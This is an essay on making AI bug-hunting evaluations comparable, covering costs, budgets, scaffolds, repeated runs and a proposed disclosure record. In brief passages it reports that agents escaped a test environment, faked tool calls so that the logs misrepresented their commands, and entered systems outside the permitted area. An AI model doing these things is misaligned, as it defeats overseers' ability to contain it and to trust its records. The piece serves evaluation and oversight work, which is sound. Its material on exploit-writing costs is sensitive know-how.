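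The local review's 120 million tokens would cost $24 at $0.20 per million, the input price of the small model in AISLE's scan, and $600 at Opus 4.6's input price of $5 per million without caching. A rented GPU that costs $2 an hour and processes 2,000 tokens a second would finish the review in about 17 hours for $33. The local review therefore uses more tokens than Strix but could easily cost less, which is why it is practical despite its token use.

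The flaw was minor. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12194* (2026) rates its severity at 2.3 out of 10, and according to NVD's *CVE-2026-12194 Detail*, an attacker needs access to a programming interface that is off by default. PentesterLab doesn't say how many false reports came with it. However, the scaffold did work on an unknown target, finding a new command-injection flaw in the hosting panel myVesta within eight hours.

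### From $350 to $4.24

Xint, which sells AI security testing, used one serious bug in Chrome's V8 engine to measure how fast the cost of an attack is falling. *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the best model in an early test spent 25 hours and $350 without finding the bug. In July a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint dates the failed search both to May and to "eight months ago", so it is unclear how long the decline took.

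Better models, lower prices, a better scaffold or luck could each have lowered the cost. From the first test to the last, cost fell by a factor of about 83 and running time by a factor of about 115. Lower prices alone can't explain both changes, because a price cut doesn't shorten a run. But these ratios compare a failed run with a successful one, and failed runs usually last much longer, so an unlucky run and a lucky run of the same model could differ almost as much.

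Separating the causes would take a few more runs. Xint could run the early model in the current scaffold, which would show how much the model matters, and the September model in the early scaffold. Pricing the tokens from every run at one date's rates would remove the effect of price cuts. Each combination would also need repeating, because a system with an unchanging 50% chance of success would produce a miss followed by two finds one time in eight.

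Xint doesn't report how many attempts went into each price. If the $4.24 is for one successful run and nine others failed at $20 each, the cost per success is $184. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, shows how to report this. GPT-5.2 solved a hard exploit-writing task in a run that cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel and puts the true cost closer to $150.

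Real improvement is still the most likely explanation for much of the fall in cost, since it fits AISI's results on newer models. But "$350 to $4.24" comes from three outcomes on one bug, so it can't be read as a rate.

### Nine bugs that Mythos had already found

*Will It Mythos?* (swelljoe, 2026) tested whether other models could find nine bugs that Anthropic credits to Mythos. swelljoe, a programmer, restored the code from before each fix and told each model which file to examine but not what to look for. The models could also read the rest of the code. This test is harder than AISLE's first test but easier than a full search, because a full search would also produce reports on all the other files.

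GPT-5.5 and MiMo, a cheaper model, each found four of the nine bugs, with no false reports. With one run per bug, that result is consistent with a true detection rate from 19% to 73%, so the test can't rank models that differ by a bug or two.

An unfinished run distorted the top score. GPT-5.5 Pro came first with 50% because it found two of the four bugs it attempted before using up its $100 budget. If the five bugs it never reached count as failures under that budget, it found two of nine, or 22%. Gemma 4 got extra attempts because its server kept crashing, and in one of them it found a bug that only Opus had found before. swelljoe points out both problems and suspects that other models would also improve with more tries.

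A larger problem, which AISLE's test shares, is that every bug on the list was found by Mythos, so Mythos would score 100% by definition. The list can't include bugs that Mythos missed and another model would have found. Mythos also found at least some of its bugs only after many attempts, about a thousand runs in the OpenBSD search, while the other models got one attempt.

Mythos looks much weaker on a list compiled differently. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested how well models find missing permission checks that let one user reach another's records. Mythos found 13.9% of them and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, although 80% of what Mythos reported was correct. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security scaffold, so the scaffold may explain the low score. Neither list shows which model is better at finding bugs in general.

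### Three models and 121 issues

In November 2026 the security company Echo ran three models once on each of three popular open-source libraries, using the same scaffold. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) carries its announcement. Filtering reduced 446 raw findings to 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. Echo sells a service that runs several models, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

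Not all of the 121 are vulnerabilities. The models rated 55 of them high or critical, and Echo tried to exploit those. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, reports that 31 were confirmed as high severity, 11 could be exploited but did less damage than the model had reported, and the exploits for the other 13 failed. GLM-5.3, one of the three models, wrote the test exploits, so an exploit might have failed because of GLM-5.3's limits and not because the finding was false. The filter also removed seven of the eight raw findings that all three models had flagged, so agreement did not guarantee quality.

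Low overlap also doesn't show that the models have different strengths. Suppose there were 287 potential issues, and each run had a one-in-six chance of reporting any one of them, whatever the model. Three runs would then give:

reported once: 287 × 3 × (1/6) × (5/6)² ≈ 100

reported twice: 287 × 3 × (1/6)² × (5/6) ≈ 20

reported three times: 287 × (1/6)³ ≈ 1

These numbers almost exactly match Echo's. Three runs of a single model might have overlapped just as little, as happened when Contrast Security ran the scanner three times, so Echo needed to run each model more than once to show a difference between the models. The calculation doesn't prove that the models are interchangeable, and it assumes that every issue is equally easy to find, which is never true.

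Only Claude Mythos 5.1 found a bug that let a malformed 512-byte input crash programs that use the npm package. An Echo researcher told Smith that GLM-5.3 never opened the part of the code containing the bug, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for another kind of attack. GLM-5.3 might have opened that code on a second run.

### What a second model is worth

Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the three searches cost about $22 with GLM-5.3, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 with Mythos. Mythos had the most findings that passed validation, but GLM found valid issues that Mythos missed. For a team that has already run Mythos, the figure to compare is therefore the cost per added bug, which is the model bill plus the cost of checking, divided by the number of new real bugs found.

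In an invented example, the team can choose between running a cheap model once and running the expensive one again. An expert costs $150 an hour.

| Second run | Model bill | Reports to check | New real bugs | Cost per added bug at 1 hour per report | At 6 minutes per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | $22 | 40 | 6 | $1,004 | $104 |
| Expensive model again | $303 | 25 | 6 | $676 | $113 |

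The more expensive model is better value for money when checking is slow, because it produces fewer false reports, but the cheaper one is slightly better value when automatic tests do most of the checking. Counting each model's findings would not show either result, because the count includes bugs the team already knows about and leaves out the work of reading the other reports.

Repeating the first model is the right baseline for this comparison. PentesterLab reports that the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 known vulnerabilities, and that pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most of the models. Another option is to run the first model in a different scaffold. Hacktron's *Open weight models vs frontier models* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 89% on one set of real bugs in Hacktron's own scaffold and 49% in Codex, though Hacktron, as the seller,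 had a strong incentive to tune its own scaffold more carefully.

For the price of Echo's Mythos search, a team could have run GLM-5.3 thirteen times or GPT-5.6 Sol ten times. Those runs might have found more bugs than Mythos did, or they might have mostly repeated the same easy finds and added several hundred false alarms. Echo ran each model only once on each library, so its data can't show which outcome is more likely.

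## What a comparable report must disclose

Many of the results above are hard to compare because their publishers left out a few facts, such as how many attempts a reported price covers. The testers usually have those facts in their logs. In 2026, evaluators and academics proposed several lists of what to publish. The main ones cover either the budget or the scaffold, so a report on vulnerability finding has to combine them and add its own fields.

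### Publishing the budget

In March 2026, AISI called on evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Without these, a reader cannot tell a weak model from a capable one that ran out of budget. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 20%, the smaller test would wrongly suggest that this model didn't need them. AISI noted that some organisations already reported their limits, but that the practice was inconsistent.

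A published limit may still be too low. In a later post, AISI describes its work on "minimum informative budgets", which it hopes to define by checking whether a model's performance has stopped improving with more compute. Suppose a model can repeatedly solve 40 of 71 puzzles with 5 million tokens per attempt, 46 with 10 million, 49 with 20 million and still 49 with 40 million. Its minimum informative budget would be about 20 million tokens per attempt. A newer model might still be solving more puzzles at 40 million, so evaluators would have to repeat the check for each generation of models.

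McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report a curve instead of a single score, state their protocol, and compare model generations across a wide range of matched budgets. They point out that both ends of the curve are useful, because the high end shows what a well-funded group could do and the low end shows what people with little money could do.

McFadyen and colleagues also show how hard it is to match budgets afterwards, because published evaluations set limits in output tokens, turns or hours. For two software benchmarks with no published token limit, they estimated a limit by measuring how many tokens their own agents had used when the turn or time limit would have applied, so the estimate depends on the agents they tested. Evaluators who set a time limit can avoid this problem by also publishing how many tokens each attempt used.

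### Describing the scaffold

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that scores on long tasks cannot support comparisons between models unless the evaluator discloses the scaffold. It proposes a disclosure card with seven headings:

- Execution: the machine, the time and step limits, and access to files and the network.
- Tools: what the model can use, and how the scaffold reports errors.
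- Context: how much text the model sees, and how the scaffold shortens or retrieves earlier material.
- Scheduling: the rules for retrying, delegating and stopping.
- Observability: the logs that the evaluator keeps.
- Verification: the checks on the agent's output.
- Governance: what the agent may do without asking a person.

The paper supports its case with an experiment on 100 software-repair tasks, in which three models each ran twice in each of three scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. The design favoured this result, because the researchers chose models with nearly equal scores on a public ranking and built scaffolds that ranged from minimal to elaborate. They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a lead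 of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. The experiment shows that the choice of scaffold can affect scores more than the choice of model, but it does not show how often this happens.

The paper calls for evaluators to run at least two models in at least two scaffolds, with the same tasks, machines and stopping rules throughout, to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

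*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a description of an agent's harness that keeps the same meaning from one product to the next. Its mandatory fields include the scaffold's exact version, the model paired with it, and eight components: planning, memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checks on output, and the handling of timeouts and retries. Sandboxing and permissions are listed separately because each can fail while the other works. For example, an agent can stay inside its sandbox and still destroy files it had no permission to touch.

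They also ask for a record of each run, because scaffolds change between releases and some agents edit their own tools and instructions while they work. The record covers the released version, the parts that may change, the starting configuration, every important change during the run, and the final configuration and outcome.

The worked example, based on the documentation for Claude Code, shows why a report must disclose more than the product name. Claude Code can keep notes from one session to the next, so a second attempt at a bug is not a fresh start unless the testers clear those notes. It also limits shell commands to 120 seconds by default, which users can raise to 600 seconds. A five-minute fuzzing run would finish only with the higher limit.

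Neither list of fields includes the number of attempts, the price of tokens or the hours people spent checking the results. Both proposals cover agents in general, and their evidence comes mostly from coding.

### A precedent from fuzzing

Fuzzing researchers faced a similar problem. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) reviewed 32 papers and found problems in every evaluation. Most of the papers did not report repeated runs, even though two runs of the same fuzzer can find different bugs.

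Klees and colleagues recommended repeated trials with statistical tests, target programs with known bugs, and time limits of at least 24 hours unless the researchers could justify a shorter limit. They also asked for a plot of performance over time, which is a success curve measured in hours instead of tokens. They warned against using "unique crashes" to count bugs, because one bug can crash a program in many ways.

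*SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that many disregarded the guidance on statistical tests. It also found that some researchers had requested and received CVE identifiers of questionable quality. A report that counts CVEs therefore still needs to state how the testers decided that a bug was real.

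### A minimum record for bug hunting

The following record combines these proposals with the fields that bug hunting needs. Each field prevents a particular mistake.

| Field | Mistake a reader could make without it |
|---|---|
| Task set and denominator | Treating a score on selected bugs as a score on all bugs |
| Model version and reasoning effort | Crediting a model with a result from another version or a costlier setting |
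| Scaffold version, and the tasks its developers tuned it on | Mistaking a better scaffold, or practice on the test tasks, for a better model |
| Tools, network access and hints | Mistaking recognition of a flaw in a supplied function for a search |
| Success feedback | Assuming that the agent can tell on its own when it is right |
| Number of attempts, and how the testers chose which to report | Comparing the best of ten runs with a single run |
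| Caps on tokens, turns, time and money | Mistaking an attempt that ran out of budget for one that could not succeed |
| Tokens by type, with a dated price list | Mistaking a price cut for a gain in efficiency |
| Successes by budget | Assuming that a ranking at one budget holds at others |
| Refusals | Mistaking a blocked request for a lack of ability |
| Validation rule | Counting false alarms, duplicates or harmless crashes as vulnerabilities |
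| Human hours | Treating the model bill as the whole cost |

The same data can produce different headline success rates depending on the denominator. In the main AnonVul test, 14.6% of all attempts succeeded, the best system succeeded in 23% of its attempts, and at least one system found 48% of the flaws. Yang and colleagues also explain that they reached their 132 flaws by starting with 154 candidates, then dropping seven that needed licensed or proprietary features and 15 that lacked enough public evidence. Readers can use this information to judge whether the exclusions made the test easier.

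A model's name may not identify the version tested. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and according to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. A reader who knew only the name might attribute the improvement to luck or a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues also report reasoning effort both as a label ("xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's) and as a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per request.

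Hints and tools can change how models rank. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 found 11.4% of the flaws without the source code, which placed it fourth of six systems, and 25% with the code, which placed it second. Network access matters too, because an agent looking for a published flaw might look up the fix.

Testers also need evidence that the agent cannot alter. Gertler and colleagues describe an independent investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. The investigators found that some agents had faked tool calls, so the logged commands differed from those the computer had run. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained such fakes, all small in scale. It is safer to validate each proof of concept by rerunning it on a clean machine.

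### Two published results in this format

The next table applies the record to AISI's March 2026 test and OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel. The AISI entry uses the text of AISI's post, while the OpenAI entry uses only the two-sentence summary at the top of OpenAI's announcement, because others tend to repeat short summaries. "Gap" marks information missing from the source used for that entry.

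| Field | AISI's test with larger caps | OpenAI's Linux search |
|---|---|---|
| Task set and denominator | Some of AISI's private cyber tasks. Gap: how many | Linux. Gap: version and parts searched |
| Model and effort | Models from before and during November 2025. Gap: names, effort | "Our cyber model". Gap: version, effort |
| Scaffold and tuning | One type of scaffold, with compaction. Gap: version, tuning | Pipeline for discovery, exploitation and patching. Gap: version, tuning |
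| Tools, network and hints | Gap | Gap |
| Success feedback | Gap | Gap |
| Attempts and selection | Gap | One run. Gap: attempts per target, any discarded runs |
| Caps | 50 million tokens per attempt | Gap |
| Tokens and price | Average about $10 per run, maximum under $60. Gap: token types, price date | $1.2 million in API costs. Gap: tokens, price per token |
| Successes by budget | Curve up to 50 million tokens | 948 flaws in total. Gap: finds at lower spending |
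| Refusals | Gap | Gap |
| Validation rule | Gap | "Validated". Gap: the test used |
| Human hours | Gap | Gap |

AISI published the limits it asked others to publish. The gaps in its report barely affect its main finding, because it compared results from the same attempts at different budgets, with the same tasks and scaffold. But another evaluator could not fairly compare a new model with AISI's curves.

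Reports could fill most of these gaps in a few words. McFadyen and colleagues do so for AISI's capture-the-flag puzzles by stating the tasks, attempts, models, feedback and validation rule.

OpenAI's full announcement has separate sections on costs and validation, and press coverage fills some of the gaps in its summary. Leong reports that the pipeline tested exploits against modern defences, including KASLR, which randomises where the kernel sits in memory, and SMEP, which prevents the kernel from executing code stored in an ordinary program's memory. An exploit that gains root under those conditions is very unlikely to be a false alarm, so this test is a strong validation rule.

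Kovacs's price per flaw follows directly from the summary, but the summary doesn't show what a smaller search would have found. A small company might copy the method if the first $100,000 produced 300 flaws, but might decide against it if that money produced 20. A plot of distinct flaws against money spent would show how many had been found at each level of spending.

Some fields need adapting for a campaign. Instead of a denominator, the searchers should give the code version and the share of files the agents read. If they didn't cap each attempt, they may need to give the total budget and the reason they stopped.

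### What developers publish about their own models

Developers have begun to publish better cost figures, as in the Anthropic and OpenAI reports that Irregular noted, but headline comparisons can still omit important numbers.

Anthropic compared how often two models turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded "two times out of several hundred attempts", while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times. The comparison omits the number of attempts Mythos Preview made. Its success rate would be 72% with 250 attempts and 20% with 900.

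The missing number of attempts casts little doubt on the claim that Mythos Preview did better, because it would have needed about 90 times as many attempts as Opus to have the same success rate. But readers need that number to know how reliably Mythos Preview writes exploits.

Developers should also say whether the model's usual safeguards were on. A customer would want results with them on, and someone assessing the danger of a stolen model would want results with them off.

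The scaffold can affect safety results too. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary tests in which OpenAI measured how often its models broke into systems outside the permitted area. Replacing OpenAI's research set-up with the scaffold and instructions from its products could reduce the rate by more than a factor of 100. This was one evaluation by the developer, and the factor may be very different elsewhere, but a reader would still need to know which set-up produced any published rate.

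### Cost, secrecy and misuse

Small groups that cannot afford large budgets can still produce most of the record at little cost, because it describes runs they have already made. A team that can afford only 2 million tokens per attempt can publish the curve up to that point and state that it is still rising, so that readers know the final score is a lower bound.

Testing several scaffolds is more expensive. At the earlier estimate of $3,550 per combination, running two models in two scaffolds would cost $14,200. Limiting the test to three attempts at each of 20 tasks would reduce the cost to $2,400. The error margins would be wide, but the test could still reveal a large change in the ranking. Short tasks can cost much less. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* puts the total cost of the final runs at about $216 for the software-repair experiment with nine combinations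 of model and scaffold.

AISI is also developing ways to forecast performance at high budgets from runs at lower budgets. Until someone has tested such forecasts on cyber tasks, evaluators should label them as estimates and keep them separate from measured results.

Companies that sell scaffolds have a stronger objection, because their prompts and workflows may be trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues acknowledge that even a description can expose design choices, but argue that public disclosure need not include source code or private prompts. A company could publish a general description and a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It would keep the files and show them to authorised auditors.

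The hash lets an auditor confirm that the company has not changed the file since publishing the result. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, so the arrangement works only if an auditor reads the file. Developers already share sensitive material this way. Anthropic, for example, gave AISI access to a version of Mythos Preview for testing. Trade secrecy mainly affects the fields for the scaffold and its tools. A company can publish its number of attempts, caps, refusals and human hours without revealing much about how its product works.

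Publishing details could also help attackers. A scaffold or a list of unfixed flaws would save them work, and a success curve with prices would show them which attacks they can afford. There is a strong case for withholding scaffolds and unfixed flaws, at least until developers have released fixes. The case for withholding costs and success rates is much weaker, because defenders need them to decide how quickly to patch, and attackers with access to the same model can measure them themselves. Testers can publish costs and success rates immediately and give the sensitive details to evaluators in confidence.

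### A short form, and who could require it

Gertler and colleagues want a small mandatory core of disclosures, with optional additions for particular fields, because the fuzzing papers suggest that researchers often ignore good advice and would ignore more of a longer list. They argue that too much detail would reproduce each product's settings and make comparison harder. They also recommend generating the scaffold's description from its configuration where possible, because a separate document soon goes out of date.

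A small team could fit the whole record into one paragraph. Here is an invented example:

> We ran Model X 3.1 at high effort in Scaffold Y 1.4, which its developers tuned on other programs. The agent had a command line, a debugger and the name of the file to examine, but no network access or success feedback. We made three attempts at each of 40 known bugs, with a cap of 5 million tokens per attempt, and report all 120. An attempt succeeded if it crashed the old version but not the fixed one. Thirty-one attempts succeeded, 12 of them within 1 million tokens, and 4 ended in refusals. We used 280 million tokens of cache reads, 24 million of cache writes and 6 million of output, which cost $296 at list prices on 1 December 2026. Checking the results took six hours.

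From this paragraph, a reader can calculate a success rate of 10% at 1 million tokens and 26% at 5 million. The model cost about $10 per success, and the total was about $39 if the checker's time cost $150 an hour. A reader can also recalculate these costs when prices change.

Someone may still have to require the record. Gertler and colleagues think leaderboards and large buyers are the most likely to do so, since they could make disclosure a condition of inclusion or purchase. They point to the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, as evidence that partial disclosure in a standard format can make products easier to audit. A US executive order formalised that process.

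Existing AI laws may not make bug-hunting results comparable. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic event logs for high-risk systems, while Colorado, South Korea and California impose narrower or different duties. According to Gertler and colleagues, none of these laws prescribes a common record of the scaffold. A company choosing between two bug-hunting services can still ask both for the same record and run both on the same code before signing a contract.
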